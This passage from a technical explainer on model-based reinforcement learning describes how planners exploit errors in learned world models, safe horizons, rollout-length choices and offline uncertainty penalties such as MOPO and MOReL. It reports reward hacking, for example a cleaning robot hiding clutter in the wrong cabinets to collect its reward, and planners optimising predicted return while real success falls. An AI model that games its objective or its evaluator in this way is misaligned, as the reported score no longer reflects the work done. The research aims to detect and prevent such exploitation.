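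A move like this exists wherever the two gradients, the directions of steepest improvement, point different ways. The only way to rule it out is for the gradients to point the same way at every policy, in which case the model and reality rank all policies identically. Agreement within one small region is enough to guarantee this, because the return in these problems is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, which lets the proof extend the agreement to the whole set. The result also holds if the set contains only policies that come close to the best possible return, so developers can't avoid the problem by excluding poor policies.

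The definition is modelled on the one for reward hacking that Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022. Theirs uses two reward functions instead of two models, and the policy that scores higher under the reward the designers wrote down scores lower under the reward they meant. The new theorem covers both problems. The paper also shows how to turn any case of model exploitation into a case of reward hacking, but the reverse isn't always possible. Suppose one policy always presses the left button, another always presses the right, and the reward depends only on the button. No model of the surroundings could make a planner rank these two policies wrongly, but a reward for the wrong button would.

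The two problems differ again when the choice is between a finite number of policies. Apart from some degenerate cases, there is then a useful reward function that avoids hacking, but the paper has no matching guarantee for models. Its counterexample is less worrying than that sounds, because every possible model ranks its three policies correctly, so no imperfect model could mislead anyone choosing among them.

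For testing, the more important difference is whether the predicted reward arrives. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by learning systems, gives the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for minimising visible clutter. The robot might hide things in the wrong cabinets and still receive the reward it predicted. In model exploitation, the predicted reward never arrives, because the real monsters fire, unlike those in the model. Comparing predicted with received reward can therefore expose a faulty model but not a faulty reward function.

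The theorem proves only that the model misranks some pair of policies, and a planner might never pick either one. The model could misrank two mediocre policies and still identify the best one correctly. The loss from a misranking could also be tiny, so the paper bases its safe planning horizon on a stricter definition that counts only misrankings above a chosen size. The proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions. This excludes a robot arm with continuous joint angles, although nothing suggests that such arms are safer.

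### Searching harder and executing the result

Developers can test whether a planner exploits its model's errors by running it from a set of starting situations with increasing effort, such as more candidate plans or more rounds of improvement. At each level of effort, they execute the chosen plan from the same start, without replanning, and record the predicted and received returns. Both should rise if the search is finding better plans, but if it is exploiting the model, the predicted return keeps rising while the received return stalls or falls.

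*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) points out that a planner can fail in two ways. It can miss a good plan that the model rates highly, or it can return a plan that the model overrates. Varying the search effort matters because more search should help with the first problem but worsen the second.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran this test on published world models that predict in a compressed image space. Their main planner used the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the smallest predicted distance from the goal, samples 300 more around those, and repeats for 30 rounds. In a task called Wall, the agent has to pass through a door into another room.

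The plan's success rate on 148 Wall problems peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then dropped to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. On every problem where Tian and colleagues could compare a plan that worked with a later one that failed, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost, so the optimiser was working correctly.

The "adversarial rate" measures this damage as the share of problems that the final plan fails, among those solved in at least one round of planning. On Wall it was 52%. Of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven had rates between 14% and 68%, and the other six had rates of 8% or below. The measure slightly overstates the damage, since a plan may reach the goal by luck in one round out of 30. But even compared with the best single stopping point on Wall, which would have solved 56% of the problems, the full search solved about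 30% fewer.

On Wall, the cause was a fault in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moved only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent's position. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal. After Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and retrained the model, the adversarial rate fell to 5% and the success rate rose to 82%.

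The usual benchmark procedure also hid the problem. It stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans get worse, then lets the agent observe and plan again. When the agent planned a second time, its success rate on Wall was 88%. An engineer who saw only that number might well have given the planner more computing time, not knowing that longer searches produced worse plans.

Detecting bad plans without executing them would take much less work, but the model's own output was of little use for this. Tian and colleagues took problems that the planner had already solved and tried to separate later plans that still worked from those that had stopped working. On Wall, predicted cost separated them correctly 51% of the time, and the distance between the plan's predicted end state and the nearest training example did so 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes sense because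 the planner had already spent 30 rounds adjusting the plan to make its predicted end state look like success. Restricting actions to the range in the training data lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%, but left it at 16% on Cube, a robot arm task where the bad plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

Comparing the plan with the movement it was supposed to produce did work. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the total action needed to get from one predicted state to the next. The planner penalized plans whose total was very different from this estimate. This raised the success rate on Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining the model. It brought no significant gain for the six planners with low adversarial rates, and five of them solved fewer problems with it, so it is worth running the test before applying the repair.

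Planners that follow the model's gradient to adjust their actions can exploit its errors, as well as planners that sample. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a gradient planner on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. They reset the simulator to 720 saved states and measured how far short of its next target the robot ended up. Ten gradient steps cut this real error from 25.3 to 23.0, but it was still 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. Meanwhile the gap between real and predicted error grew from 8.6 to 16.7, so nearly all the later improvement existed only in the model's predictions.

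The same model could still tell good plans from bad ones when the gradient search hadn't produced them. Given eight action sequences from its training recordings, it picked the best one 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Given eight plans from the gradient search, it picked the best 12% of the time. Part of that drop would probably occur even with a decent model, because plans from the same search have similar scores. But similar scores can't explain why the average gap between real and predicted error was also far larger for the searched plans, at 17.4 against 1.9. When Liu and colleagues instead had a separate network propose 100 plans and used the world model only to choose among them, the real error was 20.2, lower than after any amount of gradient search they tested.

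A drop in return under harder search can have other causes, so the test needs a control. Bakshi and Bose reversed the usual arrangement by giving their planner the true physics but a reward learned from people's preferences between pairs of clips. As a control, they also ran the planner with the true reward. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, harder search cut the true return from 480 to 262 with the learned reward but raised it from 884 to 980 with the true one, so the learned reward caused the drop. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, harder search cut the return from 468 to 356 with the learned reward, which would have looked like exploitation without the control. But harder search also cut the return from 575 to 396 with the true reward, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead, too few to predict that the robot was going to fall over.

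The results also show that a learned reward can do well on held-out data and still mislead a planner. The learned rewards agreed with 75% to 97% of the preference labels held out from training. Yet when the reward was trained on one author's 300 labels for a drawer-opening task, all but the gentlest searches left the drawer shut in all 20 runs. The policy that the planner started from opened it in 10 out of 10 runs.

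### Where exploitation was mild

Some planners pass tests for model exploitation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the predicted return of each executed plan with the return that the agent received from that step on. With 10-step plans, the predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 across planners, and a planner that combined gradients with sampling was no worse than sampling alone. The paper attributes the gap to the value estimate at the end of each plan, which was deliberately trained to lean towards good outcomes. A bias that all plans share has little effect on which one is chosen. The gap grew somewhat with longer plans, to between 2.41 and 2.56 at 30 steps.

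*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes a planner that searches very little. At each step it takes five action sequences based on an already trained policy, improves each with a single gradient step, executes the first action of the best one and then plans again. Spieler and Behnke checked for exploitation by comparing predicted and actual return on one task, Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent swings up a two-link pendulum. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They think this is probably because the horizon was short enough (15 steps in this version) and because replanning at every step corrects for some of the model's errors.

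Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the horizon or turn off replanning, so it can't show how much each contributed. The small amount of search may matter just as much. Choosing the best of five equally good plans overrates the winner by only about 1.16 standard deviations, and a single gradient step can't move the actions far from those the policy proposed. In separate tests, Spieler and Behnke found that more gradient steps or a longer horizon could lower performance in some environments, and they suspect model error is the cause.

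In Dog Run, a much harder task in which the agent has to control 38 actions at once, episodes in which the agent's five value networks disagreed more tended to have lower returns, with a rank correlation of −0.80. Disagreement between networks may therefore be a useful warning sign, unlike a single model's score. But it could also be a result of poor performance, because an agent that has already stumbled will end up in unfamiliar states, where the networks would disagree even if the planner had not exploited any model errors.

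## Choosing how many steps to imagine

A short horizon gives a planner fewer chances to exploit its model, but it also leaves out later consequences. Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two corridors, and one is quicker for the first ten steps but then ends at a locked gate. That corridor looks better in a five-step rollout. A 20-step rollout is long enough to reach the gate, but by then the robot's predicted position may be so far off that the gate never appears.

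Many agents soften this problem by predicting k steps and then adding a learned estimate, V, of the return still to come:

estimated return = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)r_k + γ^k V(s_k)

Here s_k is the last predicted state. The world model predicts the rewards and s_k, and a separate network estimates V. With γ = 0.99, the value estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps, 37% after 100 and 0.004% after 1,000. A longer rollout therefore relies more on the world model and less on the value estimate, so the best length depends on how accurate each is.

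However long its rollouts are, the agent can still observe and replan after every real step.

### A horizon that rules out large misrankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formula for how far ahead an agent can safely care about rewards, given the error in its model:

H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

- δ is the model's largest one-step error, in total variation distance, over every state and every action.
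- ε is the largest misranking that the designer will accept. A misranking exceeds ε if the model prefers one policy by more than ε when the other is really better by more than ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so ε = 1 is the most that an agent can earn in one step.
- H is the longest safe effective horizon. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or roughly how many steps ahead count in a decision. If it is no longer than H, the model can't misrank any two policies by more than ε.

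With ε = 1, the formula reduces to H = 1 + 1/√δ. An error of δ = 0.01 gives a horizon of 11, and δ = 0.0001 gives 101, so reducing the error a hundredfold lengthens the horizon only about tenfold.

The proof uses Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma, which bounds the error in any policy's predicted return by h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ), where h is the effective horizon. With h = 11 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1. For the model to predict that one policy is better by more than 1 when the other is actually better by more than 1, its errors on the two policies would have to add up to more than 2. They can add up to at most 2, because neither error can exceed 1.

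The horizon grows so little as the model improves partly because ε is kept at 1. The largest possible return grows with the horizon, so a misranking of 1 is 9% of the maximum at a horizon of 11 but only 1% at 101. If the designer accepts misrankings of up to 10% of the maximum return, the same inequality gives a horizon of about 12 for δ = 0.01 and about 1,112 for δ = 0.0001, which is almost a hundred times as long.

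H limits the discount factor, not the number of predicted steps. A horizon of 11 means setting γ to about 0.91, so a reward 30 steps away counts for about 6% of its value. The guarantee holds, but the robot will largely ignore a charger 30 steps away.

In practice, the main difficulty is finding δ. A replay test measures average error on the recorded states and actions, while δ is the worst error anywhere, including in unrecorded situations. Suppose a model is perfect except at one locked door, where it predicts a push will work 80% of the time. Then δ is 0.8, and the safe horizon for ε = 1 falls to about 2.1, even if the robot never goes near that door.

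The worst-case limit can also be far too high. The paper compares the formula with two small examples, each with three states and an effective horizon of 10. The largest misrankings were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem's limits were 8.79 and 8.52. No formula based on δ alone can give a lower limit, because some models reach this one. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the horizon depends on model error than for choosing a specific horizon.

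### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, found a practical way to keep rollouts short without shortening the task. Many earlier methods started every rollout at the beginning of the task, so an agent needed 800 predictions in a row to learn about step 800. Researchers often cut benchmark tasks short to make this manageable. The new method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), starts its rollouts from states that the agent has really visited, at any point in the task. These are called branched rollouts. MBPO repeats four steps:

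1. The agent acts in the real environment with its current policy and stores what happens.
2. Every 1,000 real steps, seven neural networks learn from the stored data to predict the next state and reward.
3. After each real step, MBPO picks 400 stored states at random and runs a k-step rollout from each. The current policy chooses the actions, and a randomly chosen network makes each prediction.
4. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm that needs no world model, updates the policy and its value estimates on the imagined steps. It makes 20 to 40 updates for each real step.

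The model's errors can build up for only k imagined steps, while the value estimates carry distant rewards back to earlier states. With k = 1, the method closely resembles Sutton's Dyna.

Janner and colleagues also derived a bound, which they hoped would show the best k:

real return ≥ branched return − 2r_max × [γ^(k+1)ε_π/(1 − γ)² + (γ^k + 2)ε_π/(1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)]

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, ε_m is the model's average one-step error on states that the data-gathering policy visited, and ε_π is how far the current policy has moved from that policy. An extra step of rollout makes the imagined states depend more on the current policy and less on the outdated one, which shrinks the expression in square brackets by γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ). But it also gives the model's errors more time to build up, which adds (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ). The increase is always at least twice the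 reduction, so the bound, taken literally, implies that the best choice is k = 0, which means not using the model at all.

This happens because the bound assumes that the model gets worse as fast as the policy changes. Janner and colleagues tested that by training models on one policy's data and measuring their errors on later policies. The more data a model had, the more slowly its error grew. They therefore replaced the assumption with ε_m′, the model's error on states the current policy visits. The model error from an extra step now adds only ε_m′/(1 − γ) to the bound's penalty, so the step improves the bound as long as γ^k ε_π is greater than ε_m′. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.10, the best length is 11 steps if ε_m′ is 0.09 and 69 steps if it is 0.05. Developers seldom know these errors well enough to use such numbers directly, but the rule shows that long rollouts need a model whose error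 is small compared with how much the policy has changed.

Janner and colleagues then tried different lengths on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit of using a model, and the best schedule increased the length from 1 to 15 steps during training. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but the policy learned less well from them than from shorter ones. At 500 steps, the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

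On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. MBPO's extra updates alone don't explain this kind of speed-up. When SAC made about as many updates on Hopper without imagined data, it learned only slightly faster than usual. There was also little sign of exploitation. The trained Hopper policy's returns in the model closely tracked its real returns, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate returns. Janner and colleagues think that short rollouts gave the policy fewer chances to exploit the model's errors.

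### Why a perfect model may not make longer rollouts pay

The 200-step result suggests that model accuracy isn't the only limit on how many imagined steps are useful. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024) tested this by removing model error. It studied value expansion, in which an agent uses imagined steps to calculate better targets for its value estimate instead of adding the steps to its training data. Each target is the sum given earlier, of k predicted rewards and a value estimate for the last state.

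One study compared a learned model with a perfect one, the simulator itself, on five control tasks. It tested rollout lengths of 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 steps, with nine training runs for each. Longer rollouts usually helped up to about five steps, but not beyond that. Even with the perfect model, final performance was at most about 20% better than with no rollout, and on most tasks the learned model did nearly as well. On four simplified Atari games, the perfect model didn't help at any length.

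One reason may be that the value estimate was already about right on average, so the extra predicted rewards had little to correct. Longer rollouts made individual targets much noisier because the policy's actions were partly random, but neither removing that noise nor changing the discount factor made long rollouts useful. Palenicek and colleagues found a clearer cause of failure in a variant that updates the policy using gradients calculated back through every imagined step. On some tasks, those gradients became enormous, and long rollouts could ruin learning even with the perfect simulator.

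This result means that a better world model is unlikely to make 30-step rollouts worthwhile for value expansion. A method that used stored real sequences and no model did about as well, and ran up to 15 times faster than five-step value expansion. The result doesn't apply to methods like MBPO, which train on imagined steps as if they were real. A perfect model would give those methods unlimited experience without more interaction with the real environment.

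### Stopping where the model is unsure

A robot's model may be reliable for 50 steps in an empty corridor but for only two beside an unfamiliar machine, and a fixed length ignores this difference. MBPO already has a way to tell these situations apart, because it trains several networks, each starting from different random settings and learning from a different random sample of the same data. The networks make similar predictions where there is plenty of data but may disagree where there is little.

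Disagreement between networks is different from randomness in the world. After seeing enough rolls of a fair die, every network will give each face a probability of one in six. The networks agree, but none can predict the next roll, and more data wouldn't help. If three networks predict that a pushed cup will stop at 12, 41 and 55 cm, and each gives only a small margin of error, they probably need more data.

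In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) used disagreement between networks to decide when to stop each rollout. In their method, MACURA, each network predicts a bell curve for the next state. MACURA measures how much each pair of curves differs in centre and width, then averages the results. If the average reaches a threshold, MACURA stops the rollout and discards that step.

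MACURA adjusts the threshold during training. Each rollout starts from a real state, where the networks should be relatively reliable, so MACURA measures their disagreement on the first step of every rollout in a batch. It takes the 95th percentile, averages this figure over all batches so far, and multiplies the average by a factor that the developer chooses. It also caps rollouts at ten steps, because errors can build up even when disagreement stays below the threshold at every step.

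MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO on most of the simulated robot tasks, especially Ant and Humanoid, and its final performance often matched or beat SAC's. But some of its advantage over MBPO came from adding random variation to its real actions, which produces more varied data. MBPO did not do this in the main comparison. On Humanoid, MACURA did much worse without this variation.

The threshold still needs some tuning. The policy exploited the model when the threshold was too loose, but learning also became unstable when it was too strict, which surprised Frauenknecht and colleagues. They suspect that the remaining imagined data was too narrow and the value networks overfitted to it.

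Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) dealt with the build-up of small errors more directly in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. When a rollout uses a randomly chosen network at each step, as in MBPO, the differences between networks act like extra randomness in the world, so over many steps the imagined states spread out more than real ones would. Their method, Infoprop, estimates how much of the variation comes from the world and how much from disagreement between the networks, and removes the part due to disagreement.

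Infoprop also keeps a running total of information loss, its term for the remaining uncertainty about the real system's state, given the model's predictions. A rollout stops if the loss on one step is above the 99th percentile for real data, or if the total exceeds a limit. That limit is 100 times the loss on a very good prediction (1st percentile). If a very good prediction loses 0.02 bits, for example, the limit is 2 bits, and a rollout that loses 0.1 bits per step ends after about 20 steps. Infoprop applies both rules to each number in the state separately, so one badly predicted joint is enough to end the rollout.

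On Hopper, Infoprop's rollouts ran for up to 100 steps, against 11 for MBPO and at most 10 for MACURA, and its imagined states still matched the real ones more closely. According to *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained on these rollouts matched or outperformed MACURA on several tasks, and clearly outperformed MBPO. But learning was unstable on Humanoid, which the paper again attributes to overfitting in the value networks. Longer and more accurate rollouts therefore didn't guarantee a better policy.

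### When all the networks are wrong together

Disagreement can detect only errors that differ between networks. Suppose a cup stops at 30 cm and three networks predict 34.9, 35.0 and 35.1 cm. The predictions span only 0.2 cm, so the rollout continues, although each is about 5 cm off.

Networks tend to make the same error when its cause is common to all of them. If all seven networks can represent a door only as "open" or "closed", none can learn about the lock, and all may predict that a push will work 80% of the time. Faulty data has the same effect. In the Wall task that Tian and colleagues studied, the stored positions moved only half as far as they should have. Every network trained on them would have learned the same mistake, and more data of the same kind would only have made the networks agree more closely.

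Both methods depend on assumptions that exclude this problem. MACURA assumes that each network is flexible enough to represent the real dynamics, and Infoprop assumes that the networks' average prediction has no significant bias. In a simple pendulum example with known physics, the MACURA paper found that areas of low disagreement were also areas of low error. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't test this problem because a pendulum has no hidden latches.

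Developers can check for shared errors by comparing the networks' disagreement with their error on real data they have not seen. Cases with low disagreement and high error matter most, because a disagreement threshold will miss them. Adding more networks of the same kind won't help much, but a new sensor, a different type of model or corrected data might.

### The case for long rollouts

*Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (Wissmann, Hein and colleagues, 2024) argues that much of the worry about long rollouts comes from considering the wrong kind. The paper calls a rollout blind if it follows preset actions, as in an open-loop test, and informed if a policy reacts to each predicted state, as in a closed-loop test. Errors can grow exponentially in a blind rollout but stay small in an informed one.

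How quickly errors grow over imagined steps depends partly on the policy. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a and adds 1 mm of new error. If a is 1.1, as it might be for a falling pole that nobody corrects, the error after 50 steps is about 1.16 metres. If the policy keeps pushing the pole back towards upright, both the real pole and the imagined one stay near the same position, so a might be 0.9 and the error would never exceed 10 mm.

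Wissmann and colleagues tested this on cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart has to balance a pole. Their model learned from 20,000 steps of random actions, under which the pole fell after about 22 steps on average. In blind rollouts, no version of the model stayed close to the real system for hundreds of steps, but in informed rollouts, every version did except the one trained for only one pass through the data.

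They then used 1,000-step rollouts to estimate the value of a policy, with γ = 0.99 and a maximum possible value of about 100. The typical error was 3.9, compared with 26.1 for a method that learned values from the same data without a world model. When they used such rollouts inside a learning algorithm, 23.3% of its iterations produced a policy that balanced the pole in every test, compared with 3.8% for the original algorithm.

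The rollouts did better because value estimates can compound errors too. The method without a world model trains its value network on targets that include the network's own earlier estimates, which is called bootstrapping. If those estimates are too high, the new ones may be too high as well. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) similarly argues that, for agents that learn only from a fixed dataset, long rollouts reduce overestimation because they replace most of the bootstrapped value with predicted rewards. But the paper accepts that compounding errors make rollouts over the full horizon unreliable in practice.

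Some evidence against long rollouts comes from blind ones. Janner and colleagues replayed a fixed sequence of 450 actions through their Hopper model 1,000 times, and the predictions spread out until the hopping motion was hard to recognise. But their 500-step training rollouts were informed, and they were also too inaccurate. Reacting to predictions helps only if the reactions reduce the error. A balancing policy does so at every step, while a hopping robot repeatedly hits the ground, where a small error can determine whether it falls. Cart-pole is also very easy to model, because its state has only four numbers and its motion is smooth between failures.

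The two studies also started with value estimates of very different quality. Palenicek and colleagues' agents kept collecting real experience, and their value estimates were already about right on average, so long rollouts could improve them only slightly. Wissmann and colleagues had only random data and poor value estimates, so even an imperfect model helped. Long rollouts are most promising when the policy corrects deviations, the imagined states stay close to the training data, and the value estimate is worse than the model. They are least promising for a planner that compares fixed action sequences, because the actions can't adjust to deviations and the search tends to pick sequences whose returns the model overestimates.

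### Setting the length

No formula yet gives the best length directly, so developers have to find it by experiment. The evidence suggests this procedure:

1. Choose the discount factor from the task. If an important reward is 50 steps away, an effective horizon of 10 is too short, whatever the model's quality. Use the safe-horizon formula to see how much model error that choice could tolerate in the worst case.
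2. Start with single-step rollouts from real states and a value estimate at the end. Also train an agent with the same number of updates and no imagined data, to check that the model helps at all.
3. Measure prediction error in the way the agent will use the model. A planner that compares action sequences needs the open-loop test, and a policy needs the closed-loop test. Rule out lengths at which the predictions are no longer useful.
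4. Train with several of the remaining lengths, such as 1, 5, 15 and 50 steps, and repeat each run with different random seeds. Choose by real return, not by the return inside the model. If two lengths do equally well, take the shorter one, which needs less computation.
5. If the model is much better in some places than in others, replace the fixed length with a disagreement threshold and a limit on total uncertainty. First check on new real data that low disagreement goes with low error, and keep a maximum length in case the networks are wrong together.
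6. Repeat the measurements after the policy or the model changes substantially. A better policy may reach states that the old data didn't cover, so a length that was safe early in training may be too long later.

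## Training a policy inside an imperfect model

A policy that learns from imagined rollouts can pick up habits based on the world model's errors. Most systems, including MBPO, limit this by repeatedly collecting new data from the real environment. The agent acts and records what happens, the world model learns from the recordings, and the policy improves on imagined rollouts. The agent then uses the improved policy to collect more data.

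This loop uses model exploitation to find the model's errors. If the policy learns the hinge shove in imagination, it tries the shove on a real door and fails, and the refitted model stops predicting success. These failed attempts do little harm when the policy is opening a door, but they can do serious harm when it is driving a car or treating a patient.

The loop can work very well where failures do little harm. In the video game Minecraft, players explore a randomly generated world, and finding a diamond takes a long series of tasks, such as gathering wood, making tools and mining iron. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer 3, an agent that learned the game from scratch by alternating between real play and imagined rollouts. Every Dreamer 3 agent trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million game steps, or about 1,400 hours of play.

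### When no trial corrects the model

In offline training, the agent has a set of recordings and can't collect more. Developers choose this when a half-trained policy would be dangerous or expensive to run, as in driving, medicine and much of robotics. The loop then runs only once, and *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes MOPO, a standard offline method, as a single iteration of MBPO. If the policy learns the hinge shove, it won't try it in the real world until training has ended.

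In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained a world model on a million recorded steps from a partly trained policy, then improved a new policy inside the model without any safeguards. At first this worked about as well as established offline methods that used no world model. But on three of four simulated robots, the policy's real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates.

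Stopping training early would have avoided the fall in real performance, but the developers of an offline system can't tell when to stop. Kidambi and colleagues could plot real performance because their "real" environment was a simulator. Inside the learned model, a policy that exploits the model's errors appears to keep improving.

### Penalising uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, made uncertain predictions less attractive to the policy. Their method subtracts a penalty from every imagined reward:

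r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the predicted reward for taking action a in state s, u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error there, and λ sets how heavily that error is penalized. Suppose the hinge shove has a predicted reward of 10 and an estimated error of 3, while an ordinary push has a predicted reward of 6 and an estimated error of 0.2. With λ = 2, the penalized reward is 4 for the shove and 5.6 for the push, so the policy learns to push. This penalty falls mainly where the model is unreliable, whereas the extra randomness that Ha and Schmidhuber used in Doom affected the whole imagined game.

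With the right λ, the penalised return can never exceed the real return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of a state is at most 1/(1 − γ). When a one-step prediction is wrong by a total variation distance of d, the error in the expected value of the next state is therefore at most d/(1 − γ). That value is discounted by γ, so the step adds at most γd/(1 − γ) to the error in the return. If u is at least as large as d everywhere, setting λ = γ/(1 − γ) makes the penalty at every step large enough to cover this error.

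Yu and colleagues use this to prove that the trained policy's real return is at least

(real return of any other policy) − 2λ × (that policy's total uncertainty in the model).

The model's predictions should have low uncertainty for the policy that produced the recordings, because the model was trained on that policy's data. The new policy should therefore do at least about as well as the old one, and it can do better if a better policy stays close to the data.

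However, the guarantee requires a large penalty. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 cancels a reward of 0.99. A policy trained with such a penalty would do almost nothing new. The guarantee also requires a u that never understates the error, and nobody knows how to calculate one for a neural network. Yu and colleagues use a rough estimate and leave λ for the developer to choose. Choosing it well may require testing several policies in the real environment, which offline training was meant to avoid.

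Their estimate of u is the largest spread that any network in a group predicts for the next state. This can penalise ordinary randomness, and it can miss gaps in what the networks have learned. If each network predicts a small spread, the penalty is almost zero even when their predictions are quite different. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, methods in this style now typically measure the disagreement between networks instead.

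MOReL already used disagreement in 2020, with a harsher consequence. It trains four networks and finds the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the rollout enters an artificial state called HALT, which has no exit and gives a reward of −κ at every step. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward from HALT is −100. MACURA also stops rollouts when networks disagree, but it only discards the doubtful step, whereas the policy in MOReL learns to avoid such steps.

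The reward assigned after a cut-off affects whether the policy learns to avoid unreliable regions. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts in these regions, but gives a reward of zero from then on. This deters a policy that could otherwise earn positive rewards. If the agent instead loses 1 point at every step, a permanent reward of zero gives it an incentive to enter those regions.

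Ending the rollout also stops a policy from making a single unfamiliar move that it might need to get from one well-known region to another. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets it take that risk. In one test, they gave MOPO recordings of a simulated robot learning to run, and changed the reward so that the robot also had to jump. MOPO's average return was 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded run. In another test, a four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531, while MBPO, which has no penalty, scored 14.

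The penalty usually helped on standard offline benchmarks, but not always. The table shows scores for Hopper, the one-legged robot, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. "Copying" means training a policy to imitate the recorded actions, with no world model.

| Recordings | Copying | MBPO (no penalty) | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything a policy did while learning | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 |
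| A half-trained policy only | 29.0 | 4.9 | 28.0 | 95.4 |
| Half-trained and expert policies | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |

MOPO beat MBPO in 11 of the 12 combinations of robot and data that Yu and colleagues tested. The exception is the last row, where the recordings included expert runs and simple copying did almost five times as well as MOPO. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often can't match an expert whose behaviour is in the data. Yu and colleagues suspect that recordings with little variety in their actions, like those in the second row, make it hard to learn a model that generalises.

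MOReL averaged 64.4 across the 12 combinations, against 36.6 for MOPO, but it also used a different algorithm to improve the policy, so the difference doesn't prove that ending rollouts is better than penalising them. Throughout training, the policy's return in MOReL's pessimistic model never rose much above its real return, which is more relevant to exploitation.

Caution can't make up for missing data. When Kidambi and colleagues replaced the partly trained policy's recordings with the same amount of random behaviour, MOReL's score fell from 3,642 to 2,354 on Hopper and from 3,663 to 1,001 on the four-legged Ant. They also proved that, in the worst case, any offline method must lose roughly this much when the recordings don't cover what the best policy would do. Pessimism has nonetheless spread beyond simulated robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement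 Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots.

### Training a model to recover from its own errors

Penalties change what the policy learns from a faulty model. Another defence is to change the model so that one bad prediction is less likely to ruin the rest of the rollout.

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) illustrates the problem with a simple game. A spaceship fires at three targets, each with a small bullseye that moves from side to side. Each shot loses 1 point, a hit earns 10, and a hit in line with the bullseye earns 10 more. The model's only input is the current image, so it can't predict which way a bullseye in the middle will move. Everything else in the game is perfectly predictable.

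This weakness is serious, even though the agent can still score by hitting the targets. When the model makes a wrong prediction, it produces an image that could never occur in the game, and within a few steps whole targets disappear. The model is almost useless for planning, although it has the lowest one-step error possible for its type.

Talvitie's remedy, introduced in 2014 as "hallucinated replay", is to include such faulty images in the training data. The real game and the model start from the same state and receive the same actions. Whenever the model produces a faulty image, it is trained to predict the real game's next state from that image. The model still mispredicts the bullseye's position, but it learns to treat a target with a misplaced bullseye as a target.

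Talvitie proves that a model's error when it predicts from its own outputs gives a tighter bound on the error in predicted returns than its one-step error does. The proof applies only when the world is deterministic and the rollout's actions don't depend on the predicted states.

Randomness can cause this method to damage a correct model. Suppose a tossed coin stays as it lands. If a perfect model's simulated coin lands tails and the real one lands heads, training teaches the model that tails turns into heads. Talvitie replies that many apparently random events are really complicated deterministic ones, such as a robot's wheel slipping on debris. That is fair, but the trainer still has to know which kind of event caused each disagreement between the model and reality.

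Recent video models use a milder version of this idea. During training, they receive slightly noisy past frames and learn to predict clean future ones, so small flaws in their own output do less damage later. Because the noisy and clean frames come from the same recording, they can't show conflicting events. But noise resembles blur more than it resembles a cup in the wrong hand, so this training protects better against blurry frames than against misplaced objects.

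### Robot policies trained in generated video

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. They usually learn by copying demonstrations. Improving them by trial and error takes many attempts, so researchers have begun to run the attempts in video world models. The policy chooses a short series of movements, the video model generates the next frames, and the policy chooses its next movements from those frames. A separate network estimates from the generated frames whether the task has succeeded.

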